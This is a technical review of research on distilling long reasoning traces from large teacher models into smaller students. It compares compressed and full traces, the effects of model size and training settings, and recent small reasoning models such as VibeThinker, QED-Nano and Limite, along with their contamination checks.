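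Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, tried to shorten traces without losing the important parts. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B, a large teacher, and had two other models rewrite each one while keeping the essential steps. The rewritten traces averaged 14% and 9% of the original length. These are the students' overall scores when the training adjusted all of their weights:

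| Student | Full traces | Cut to 14% | Cut to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |

Full traces gave the best results in every row, and again with LoRA and with gpt-oss-120B as the teacher. As a control, Griot and colleagues cut the original traces off at the length of the shorter rewrites. Full traces also did better than these cut-off traces. The rewrites usually matched or beat the cut-off traces, so what a short trace keeps matters.

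Some of that advantage may come from the amount of training. Each student made one pass through its set, so those with full traces trained on roughly three to eight times as many tokens, and extra training on long traces can help a lot by itself. The questions were also a poor test of long reasoning. More than 60% came from medical exams, and most of the rest were easier mathematics problems. The full traces for the largest medical set averaged only about 2,000 tokens, including the answers, so it isn't surprising that removing most of such a trace can lower a student's accuracy by only a few points.

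The one exception in mathematics was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 67.1% with full traces and 70.2% with the milder rewrite, because students trained on full traces more often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before they answered. Shorter examples may be better for a student that imitates long traces but can't control the length of its own. But on medical questions, full traces led by 4.7 to 8.5 points among the three larger students. Griot and colleagues think this is because medical traces are full of details that a rewrite loses, such as drug names and doses. If so, the students were using the content of the traces.

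OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also found that exact traces work better. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. The advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning. O'Shei gives no scores, so the advantage could be large or small, and OpenAI was arguing for keeping exact traces private. Still, the result is in the same direction as Griot and colleagues' result, and the tasks were harder and more practical.

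Both results are consistent with the damage tests. A summary removes the false starts, the checks and the links between steps along with the surplus detail, so a student model that needs structure should do worse when trained on summaries. These comparisons do rule out the idea that a student needs only the gist of a trace.

### Leaving the trace out

When a student is trained without any trace, the outcome depends heavily on what it could already do. Griot and colleagues trained some students on final answers alone. With LoRA, Qwen3.5-9B-Base reached 78.1% on this data, against 86.2% with full traces. When the training adjusted all its weights, it fell to 55.0% and almost never stopped writing before the limit. Training only on the tokens of the trace, and not on those of the question and the answer, is less risky. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues found in *Distilling the Essence* that this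 can work.

The opposite result comes from work on agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. A penalty kept each student's own writing close to how it wrote before training. When allowed to think again at test time, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher. On AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents, Qwen3-4B rose from 7% to 18% and Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised Qwen3-4B to 35%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, training on actions and summaries raised the same 4B model to 48% on AppWorld, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

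So a student can learn a lot from a teacher whose traces it never reads. But Qwen3-4B was already a reasoning model that Alibaba had trained to write long traces. The penalty protected that skill while Kopiczko and colleagues taught the model what to do in these tasks. The students that Griot and colleagues trained on answers alone had no such protection. *CoT-Proxy* is therefore evidence that long reasoning, once learned, carries over to new behavior, but it doesn't show that summaries could have taught a base model to reason at length.

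### Whether learning a behavior counts as elicitation

The damage tests make it unlikely that the gains come from students memorizing the particular answers and calculations in the traces. They provide less evidence about whether students learn mathematical methods from the traces, because a trace with a wrong index still demonstrates cancellation, and one with random digits still names the theorem and sets up the right equation. None of these tests removed the methods while keeping everything else.

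A learner can also acquire a new skill without learning any new facts. Long division uses only subtraction and the multiplication table, but a child who knows both still has to learn it. If checking and backtracking are like that, the behavioral hypothesis could be true and the elicitation view false. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes post-training as the stage that elicits behavior, such as reasoning through mathematics problems. Used that broadly, "elicit" applies to nearly any fine-tuning, whether or not the model already had the ability.

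A better test is what the original model could do with more attempts. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, training on correct traces raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy from 19.1% to 42.8%. Its pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore in solving more reliably the problems that the model could already solve sometimes, and some of that may just be learning to state an answer properly. Pass@16 rose by about 7 to 12 points for all four students, so training did let them solve some problems that they hadn't solved in 16 attempts before.

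Li and colleagues found something similar on OlympiadBench, where their fine-tuned students did about as well with one attempt as the original models did with 2 to 16, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 10% even with eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning. We would expect this if fine-tuning elicits existing ability, since that model had less to elicit. The AIME result is harder to explain by elicitation, because the student trained on 920 R1 traces scored higher with one attempt than its base model did with eight.

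The strongest evidence that the model already had the mathematical ability comes from training it on a different subject. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on traces for science questions, and its average on the five mathematics tests rose from 19.1% to 44.6%, a slightly larger gain than from training on mathematics. Science traces contain some algebra but hardly any competition mathematics.

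The reasoning ability that fine-tuning can elicit seems to depend on a model's pre-training. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are about the same size and started at 20.1% and 17.5% on those tests. The same correct traces raised the Qwen model by 19 points and the Llama model by 12. Size can't explain that gap, but the models differ in more than pre-training. Meta had already trained the Llama model as an assistant, and the teacher was a Qwen model, whose style may be easier for a Qwen student to copy.

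## The same traces given to models of different sizes

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are roughly the same size but come from different model families, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. A better test of size gives identical traces to small and large models from one family. These models share a developer and much of their training text, so if the small ones learn less, size is the most likely reason.

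*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that worked examples in the prompt helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. The 32B students of s1 and LIMO are far below that size, so parameter count alone can't have set the threshold.

### Twenty-nine traces and a very small update

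*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that fine-tuning on just 29 traces from R1 substantially improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. The smaller models did get better at predicting the tokens of traces they hadn't trained on, so they learned to imitate R1's writing without learning to solve more problems.

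Du (2025) reports a similar success at 32B. The base model Qwen2.5-32B, lightly fine-tuned on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, outperformed the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so a 32B model has about 20 times as many to adjust as a 1.5B model. The larger model may have learned more from the 29 traces only because it had more room to store the information in them. The same study tested this with a rank-1 LoRA, which trains only one column and one row of numbers for each weight matrix, or 10,240 numbers for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix.

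The rank-1 LoRA trained about 10 million parameters, 0.03% as many as full fine-tuning of the 32B model, and the model still improved substantially. Full fine-tuning of the 1.5B model trains 150 times as many parameters as that LoRA. The larger model's advantage must therefore come mostly from what its frozen weights already contained, as the elicitation view predicts.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) also trained a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The LoRA recovered 73% to 90% of the benchmark performance of full fine-tuning, and its activations responded to behaviors specific to reasoning.

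If the 29 traces average 10,000 tokens, an update of ten million numbers still has more than 30 numbers for every token of training text, so it could memorize all the traces. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, a hundred numbers take up 200 bytes, about two sentences of text, so they could hold hardly any new knowledge. That result isn't specifically about long traces, however.

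A larger model trained on the same text also retains more of it. The rank-1 result shows that the 32B model had more to elicit, but this could be because it computes better or because it retained more mathematics. Pre-training may also lower the model size at which a few traces are enough. Kopiczko and colleagues found that 400 traces were enough for the 7B Olmo 3 model, whose mid-training data already included reasoning traces.

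### When long traces make a model worse

Results for small models change with more data. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5B to 14B parameters. They used six sets of 8,000 to 220,000 verified R1 traces and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

Training on 8,000 traces usually lowered a model's score. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%. The larger models recovered quickly as the number of traces grew. The 14B model was well above its original score with 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to score slightly above its original result. The smallest models never recovered. With all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down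 from 24%.

Luo and colleagues call the initial drop Long CoT Degradation. They attribute it to the student picking up the style of a long trace before it learns to carry out the steps reliably. The student starts to recheck and redo its work, and its answers get much longer. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so errors compound, as discussed in the theory section.

They tested the two parts of this explanation separately. To measure style, they counted a response as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" or "think again" and GPT-4o-mini judged it reflective. Among the Qwen models, the share of reflective responses on MATH-500 rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. For the 1.5B and 3B models, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones. Harder problems may account for some of this difference,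 since they tend to produce both more reflection and more text.

The accuracy test used 400 arithmetic problems written to require no mathematical insight. Each is an expression with 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result is also a whole number. Training on 8,000 traces reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 30% and lengthened its average response from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Models trained on this many traces often wrote "wait" repeatedly, restated the same equation and made similar mistakes each time. After training on 64,000 traces, models checked their steps more effectively.

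This is good evidence that models learn the style of long reasoning before the skill, but weaker evidence that errors accumulate. An extra check can't make a correct answer wrong unless the model acts on a wrong result. Endless repetition could also explain much of the drop in accuracy. If 19% of the 7B model's responses ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens and the rest stayed at 600, the average would also be about 3,600. The cut-off responses would count as wrong even if every calculation in them was right.

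The damage also affects later reinforcement learning (RL). Luo and colleagues applied RL to three versions each of the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen models: the original, one trained on 8,000 traces and one trained on 128,000. The models trained on 8,000 traces stayed less accurate than the originals throughout RL. Those trained on 128,000 improved faster than the originals and reached much higher accuracy.

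The 128,000 traces had left the 0.5B model worse than before, but RL then raised its score to 13% above the baseline and more than 60% above where RL started (apparently relative gains, since its scores were near 14%). RL also quickly shortened its responses, perhaps because attempts longer than 8,192 tokens couldn't earn a reward. The gains suggest that the model had learned something useful from the traces that its score after fine-tuning didn't show. Its failure to improve with 220,000 traces therefore doesn't prove that it was too small to learn from them.

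### Why 8,000 traces hurt when 1,000 helped

These results seem to contradict s1 and LIMO, in which about a thousand traces greatly improved a 32B model. One obvious difference is that Luo and colleagues chose traces at random, after checking the answers and removing the longest traces. But in the s1 experiments, a thousand random traces still improved the 32B model, though by less than selected ones did.

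Training settings probably matter more. Luo and colleagues kept the number of weight updates at about 3,000 to 4,000 in every run by averaging each update over 8 traces for the smallest set and 128 for the largest. They used the same learning rate throughout. The models with the fewest traces therefore had the noisiest updates, and some of the damage may come from that noise. Luo and colleagues chose the settings after a preliminary search, but their experiment can't separate the effect of noisier updates from the effect of having fewer traces.

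Results at 14B may depend heavily on such details. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 2,500 traces with the same learning rate, but averaged each update over 32 traces and made 640 updates. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 61.7%. So a 14B model can gain a lot from fewer traces than the number that hurt Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But Qwen3-14B-Base had different pre-training and hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, so the training settings may not fully explain the difference.

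Ren and colleagues also allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, twice the limit in *Through the Valley*. The 32B student that Hu and colleagues trained on R1 traces averaged nearly 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 answer, so a limit of 16,384 would cut off many of even a good reasoner's answers. The limit hurts scores most early in training, when students' answers are longest.

Testing too early can also make successful training look like a failure. Ren and colleagues tested their models at intervals during training on about 20,000 traces. At first, answers became much longer and accuracy often dipped, especially outside mathematics. Later, answers got shorter and accuracy rose above its original level. Luo and colleagues found the same dip and recovery as they added traces, but here it appeared within a single run on a fixed set. The small models that gained nothing from 29 traces may have stopped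 training before their accuracy recovered.

Size still mattered when Ren and colleagues kept the traces and settings the same. They trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on the 20,000 traces for eight passes. The 14B model improved on mathematics, programming and science. The 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The smaller models also kept writing longer answers until the end of training. Of these experiments, this one supports the capacity view most clearly, because the models belong to one family and the traces were identical.

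But a larger model from another family did much worse. The same study included InternLM2.5-20B, an older model with weaker mathematics, and a second set of traces about Countdown. In this arithmetic game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance making 49 from 4, 6 and 25 by adding 25 to 4 × 6. The traces are full of trial, error and checking but contain almost no mathematical knowledge. These are the AIME 2024 scores:

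| Base model | Before training | Mathematical traces | Countdown traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 47.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% | 66.0% | 41.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7% | 16.7% | 2.3% |

Traces of a number game nearly tripled the 14B Qwen model's score on a hard mathematics competition. The game can't have taught it the necessary algebra or geometry, so the model must have known them already, as the elicitation view requires. The 20B InternLM model gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same game, though it improved on other tests, for example from 34.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model may need enough prior knowledge of a subject to apply the search procedures to it. In their experiments, "capability" means knowledge from pre-training and mid-training as well as the number of parameters.

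### Strong teachers and small students

The teacher may also be too advanced for the student. Li, Yue and colleagues called this the small model learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025). They found that students with 3B parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long traces or from much larger teachers, and often did better with short traces or a smaller teacher. To address this, they proposed mixing long and short traces, or traces from large and small teachers.

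*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments with the original code and data, and also reported the students' scores before training. The students were Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models from 0.5B to 32B, and the training problems came from MATH. In most cases, fine-tuning made the student worse. The original comparison was therefore largely between students that training had damaged to different degrees, so it provides little evidence about how to teach a small model well.

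They also examined an earlier remedy for the gap and found that its benefit came largely from training settings that led to fewer updates. Fewer updates will look like an improvement when the training itself does harm.

The original experiments kept only problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of the traces, but it removes a strong teacher's advantage of solving more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues dropped this filter and moved to 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, choosing tasks on which the teachers did much better than the students. With these changes, fine-tuning now usually helped.

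In 8 of the 11 tasks where fine-tuning worked, the weaker of two teachers, a 14B and a 72B model, was better for the smallest students but lost that advantage with larger ones. The same pattern appeared in only 2 of 10 tasks when comparing short traces with long ones. A much more accurate teacher was at least as good for students of every size, probably because it supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many correct examples.

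The gap seems real, but it was uncommon for long traces in these tasks. The tasks include sorting words and closing brackets, which are very different from AIME problems. Each test also had only about 100 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is 5 percentage points, so some of the patterns could be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that short traces can suit a small student model. Training on the mostly short traces that Yu and colleagues used nearly quadrupled Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average mathematics score. The same base model gained almost nothing from the long traces that Ren and colleagues generated with Qwen3-32B. The tests and baselines differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

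Another possible remedy is to train a medium-sized model on the large model's traces, then have it write the examples for the small one. The results with 14B and 72B teachers give this some support, but a teacher can be too weak, as the 0.6B teacher was for Olmo 3.

On-policy distillation, the subject of Lu's article of that name, addresses a different weakness. In ordinary distillation, the student practices predicting the next token only after text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation trains it on that text:

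1. The student writes its own trace for a problem.
2. The teacher reads the trace and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training lowers the average of log(p/q), where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's.

If both models give a token a probability of 0.9, the term is zero. If the student gives a wrong number a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the term is log 50, or about 3.9, and training lowers the student's probability for that number. The student therefore gets feedback on its own errors and on what it writes after them. In a related method, the teacher writes the trace, but the student replaces tokens to which it gives too low a probability, and the teacher continues from each replacement.

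This looks well suited to the problem in *Through the Valley*, where students imitated the form of checking while repeating their mistakes, but Luo and colleagues didn't try it. In practice, many small models can learn from a strong teacher's text but not from its probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models often don't release token probabilities, and that models from different families may divide text into tokens differently.

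### Long traces or a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget can train a small model on long traces or a larger model on ordinary answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason*, compared the two options. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one version or the other. One training set had 1.3 million general questions and the other had 300,000 mathematical ones. These are the average scores on open-ended mathematics problems, including AIME and MATH-500:

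| Student | General set, ordinary answers | General set, long traces | Mathematical set, ordinary answers | Mathematical set, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| 1.5B | 24.1% | 43.7% | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| 3B | 39.9% | 55.4% | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| 7B | 45.0% | 66.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| 14B | 53.6% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 81.3% |

With the general set, long traces raised the 1.5B model's average score by almost 20 points, nearly as much as they raised the 14B model's. This is evidence against the idea that a 1.5B model is too small to benefit from long traces, and it suggests instead that small models need far more examples. However, the average includes GSM8K, a set of easy school problems on which a small model has more room to improve.

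Very small models still struggled. With the mathematical set, the 0.5B model did worse with long traces than with ordinary answers, and on general open-ended questions it scored 8.2% instead of 31.8%. The 14B model lost less than two points on the same general questions.

On open-ended mathematics, the 3B model with long traces slightly outscored the 14B model with ordinary answers. But if the 3B model writes seven times as many tokens, a typical ratio for such tasks in the study, it uses about 1.5 times as much computation as the 14B model (parameters times tokens gives 3 × 7 = 21, against 14). Its weights, however, take only about a fifth of the memory.

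Training on long traces also takes more computation, because they are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. Boizard and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on ordinary answers matched a 1.5B model trained on long traces in open-ended mathematics, using 1.6 times less training computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model trained on ordinary answers matched a 3B model trained on long traces, using a fifth of the training computation.

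The study concludes that long traces are worth the computation only on open-ended tasks and only from 7B parameters upward. The 7B threshold is somewhat uncertain because it relies partly on extrapolation. A 7B model that writes seven times as many tokens uses about as much computation as a 49B model giving ordinary answers, but the largest model tested was 14B. Above that size, the comparison uses curves fitted to the smaller models.

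Small models waste a lot of the computation they use on long traces. Traces for wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right answers, with the largest ratio at 0.5B, and the small models gave more wrong answers. *Optimizing Memory vs. Accuracy in Reasoning Models Cannot Be Scale-Agnostic* similarly finds that, for models of 4B parameters or fewer, a fixed memory budget is better used on a larger model than on longer output.

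When Boizard and colleagues trained student models on ordinary answers first and used long traces only for the last quarter of the examples, the students got most of the benefit of long traces on open-ended mathematics with much less training compute. When the two formats were shuffled together, students trained on 25% to 50% long traces improved at mathematics but kept their answers short, while those trained on more than 50% wrote long traces by default. The shuffled results support mixing long and short examples better than the original learnability experiments do.

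## Small reasoning models that were trained heavily

When models of different sizes train on identical traces, the small ones usually gain less, but this doesn't show how far a small model can get with far more training. Several teams have trained models of 1B to 4B parameters much more heavily, and these models match some models hundreds of times larger at competition mathematics. Each release shows that a model of a certain size can reach a certain score, but the developers changed the data, the teacher and the RL method together, so it's usually hard to tell which of them mattered.

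### The students of R1

DeepSeek released the first well-known family alongside R1 in January 2025, after fine-tuning existing models of 1.5B to 70B on about 800,000 examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these students reason better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, retested them with 16 attempts at each problem:

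| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.5% | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.8% | 48.8% | 41.5% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.2% | 67.5% | 50.8% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 11.2% | 69.6% | 56.2% |
| 70B | Llama | – | 65.4% | 50.0% |

The four Qwen models started at about the same level, but the 14B model gained more than three times as much as the 1.5B model. The two smallest had an advantage because Alibaba had already specialized them in mathematics. Above 14B, size made much less difference, and the 70B Llama student scored below the 32B Qwen student, probably because their pre-training differed.

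Distilling R1 also worked better for small models than RL alone. DeepSeek's early RL trial on a 7B model produced no meaningful gain on AIME, whereas the 7B student distilled from R1 reached 48.8%. At 32B, the student that Hu and colleagues trained on 920 R1 traces beat three models that other teams had trained with direct RL.

### VibeThinker

A 1.5B model can score far higher than 28%. In November 2025 the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same base model as DeepSeek's smallest student. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that it scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, 74.4% on AIME 2025 and 50.4% on HMMT 2025, averaged over 64 attempts of up to 40,000 tokens each. The original R1 scored 79.8%, 70.0% and 41.7% on the same tests.

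The training began with supervised fine-tuning, mostly on public data. Xu and colleagues saved versions of the model during this stage and measured the pass@k of each in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. They picked the best version for each field and averaged the weights of the four. They chose by pass@k because a model that finds many different solutions gives RL more solutions to reinforce.

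The RL stage then concentrated on problems that the model solved about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts at a problem, its weight in training is

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

and λ sets how sharply the weight falls. At p = 0.5, D is zero and the weight is 1. At p = 0.9, D is 0.37, so with λ = 5 the weight would be 0.16. Xu and colleagues credit these techniques for the result, but they publish no scores with either one left out, and they don't give the number of traces. Better data could explain much of the gain over DeepSeek's student.

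They put the cost at $7,800 (3,900 GPU-hours), about a fortieth of what DeepSeek spent on R1's post-training. That covers the fine-tuning and RL but not pre-training the Qwen model or creating the public datasets.

VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. It started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialized in programming, and went through many more stages, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe:

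1. Strong teacher models wrote several traces for each problem, and the student made five passes through those that survived filtering.
2. It made two more passes through a hard subset. This kept only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.
3. RL followed in mathematics, then programming, then science, with room for 64,000 tokens. A further round in mathematics gave shorter correct answers a slightly higher reward.
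4. The developers collected correct traces from the RL stages and fine-tuned a single model on them.
5. A last round of RL trained the model to follow instructions.

The description of these stages doesn't include the number of traces either. The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 94.2% and 80.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it scored 76.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 78.3%.

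Those scores are averages over single attempts. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that uses far more computation on each problem. The model makes 32 attempts, lists five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each attempt's vote is weighted by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one refuted claim cuts the weight to 0.8⁵, or about a third. This method raised the AIME 2026 score to 97.1%.

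### QED-Nano and written proofs

AIME problems require only a numerical answer, which a model can sometimes get right through faulty reasoning, so proofs are a stricter test. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write proofs, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already a reasoning model.

Training began with fine-tuning on 7,500 proofs of 4,300 olympiad problems, both correct and incorrect, generated by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685B model. For RL, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme of up to seven points for each problem, and a 20B model graded the attempts. Part of the RL trained the model to continue from a summary of its own earlier work.

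Unlike the VibeThinker reports, this one gives scores for each stage:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After the 7,500 proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After RL | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With scaffold | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
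| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

Training on the teacher's proofs produced nearly all of the single-attempt gain on IMO-ProofBench, while RL produced most of the gain on IMO-AnswerBench. After the first stage, the model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeating itself until it reached its length limit, even though no training example was longer than 45,000. Smaller students showed similar damage in *Through the Valley*. RL shortened the answers again.

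The scaffold is a program that has the model make several attempts in parallel and then work from summaries of them. It used about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. Qu and colleagues list a scaffold only for QED-Nano, so the fairer comparison is between QED-Nano's 40.0% without the scaffold and its teacher's 57.9%. They estimate that, even with the scaffold, QED-Nano costs at most a third as much to run as Gemini 3 Pro.

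Gemini 3 Pro also graded the test proofs, which might favor a model trained on Gemini's marking schemes. A team member experienced in judging such proofs checked a sample and agreed with most of the grades, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly too high.

### Limite 1B

The smallest of these models is the only one that its developers pre-trained themselves. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, trained a model with 1.04 billion parameters from scratch on 237 billion tokens, about 4% of the amount used for Olmo 3. Nearly half of the text was problems with solutions, many of which included reasoning traces. The network has 48 layers, unusually many for its size, because the team suspected that hard mathematics benefits from more sequential steps. They published no test of that idea on the finished model.

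The developers then distilled VibeThinker-3B into Limite, using 5.5 million solutions totaling 26 billion tokens. At each position, Limite learned the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the one token the teacher produced. After a short round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, the developers alternated three RL runs with fine-tuning on new traces from larger Qwen models. The fine-tuning targeted topics where Limite was weak.

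On AIME 2026, the pre-trained model scored 17% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Distillation raised the score to 81.7%, with a much higher token limit, and the later training stages raised it to 94.0%. The later stages helped more on harder problems. On the Apex Shortlist, a set of difficult competition problems, the score rose from 23.3% after distillation to 50.8% after the later stages, though a small part of that gain came from a further increase in the token limit. The finished model writes about 30,000 tokens per AIME problem and 75,000 per Apex problem.

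Prignano and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem and tested many other models the same way. Limite matched its 3B teacher on AIME 2026 and beat it on HMMT 2026, 83.6% to 79.0%. The best large models were still well ahead on the hardest sets. The 753B GLM 5.2 has reported scores of 68.1% on the Apex Shortlist and 56.7% on ArXivMath, whose questions come from recent research papers. Limite scored 25.1% on ArXivMath.

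### How much training the small models needed

Together these models refute the claim that long reasoning requires tens of billions of parameters. A model with one billion can write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and solve most AIME problems. DeepSeek's conclusion that RL from a base model depends heavily on size may still be right, because none of these models learned that way. Their developers all describe the first post-training stage as distillation, so the models don't show that a small network could learn long reasoning without it.

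These models also don't support the idea that a few examples are enough. Limite's distillation set has about 6,700 times as many solutions as LIMO's 817 traces, and Limite had already been pre-trained on text full of worked mathematics. QED-Nano's 7,500 proofs are closer in number to the small fine-tuning sets, but they were used to train a model that could already reason at length. If elicitation means a small amount of training, nobody has shown that it would have produced any of these results.

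### Checks for contamination

A small model could also score well by memorizing test problems. The developers all filtered their training data, but some filters were stronger than others. For VibeThinker-1.5B, Xu and colleagues used a filter like DeepSeek's that looks for matching ten-word sequences, which would miss a paraphrased problem. They also argue that the Qwen base model is older than AIME 2025, but that doesn't rule out test problems in the data they added during training.

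The 2026 competitions are a cleaner test for memorization because they took place after VibeThinker-1.5B's release. Prignano and colleagues measured its scores at 70.9% on AIME 2026, compared with 72.9% on AIME 2025, and 47.3% on HMMT 2026, compared with 50.5% the year before. If memorization had produced the 2025 scores, the 2026 scores should have been much lower.

AIME 2026 is weaker evidence for the two later models because their training data could include its problems. VibeThinker-3B came out four months after the exam, and a small part of Limite's web text dates from early 2026. Limite's developers filtered by meaning as well as wording, which should catch some paraphrases.

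For VibeThinker-3B, a better test is a set of LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, just before its release. The model made four attempts at each problem and passed on 123 of 128, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. But there were only 32 problems, and the ranking is odd in places. GLM-5 beats VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench but passed on only 98 attempts here. The contests are therefore good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new programming problems, but poor evidence that it is better than much larger models.

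### Newly written and reworded problems

Size matters more on problems that look less like the training data. *Soohak* is a set of mathematics problems that its organizers commissioned and have kept private. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 family on its 702 easier problems, which run from school olympiads to early graduate work, and on 340 harder ones, many close to research. These are pass@3 scores:

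| Qwen3 model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.75% | 2.94% |
| 1.7B | 46.30% | 5.59% |
| 8B | 60.68% | 8.82% |
| 14B | 66.38% | 12.06% |
| 32B | 70.80% | 15.29% |

On the harder set, that is a rise from 10 problems to 52. The true effect of size may be larger. Son and colleagues accepted most problems only after certain open models, including the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, had failed them, which lowers the scores of the models used to filter them. The default limit of 16,384 tokens also lowered scores. With a limit five times as high, the 235B Qwen3 model rose from 15.00% to 22.35% on the harder set.

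Results from two models in a later release suggest that stored knowledge matters more here than computation per token. One model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, yet it outscored a model that uses all of its 4 billion, by 71.23% to 63.25% on the easier set and 15.59% to 8.24% on the harder one.

These tests included none of the heavily trained small models, so *Soohak* shows how size affects performance within an ordinary family of models, not the most that a 1B or 3B model could do.

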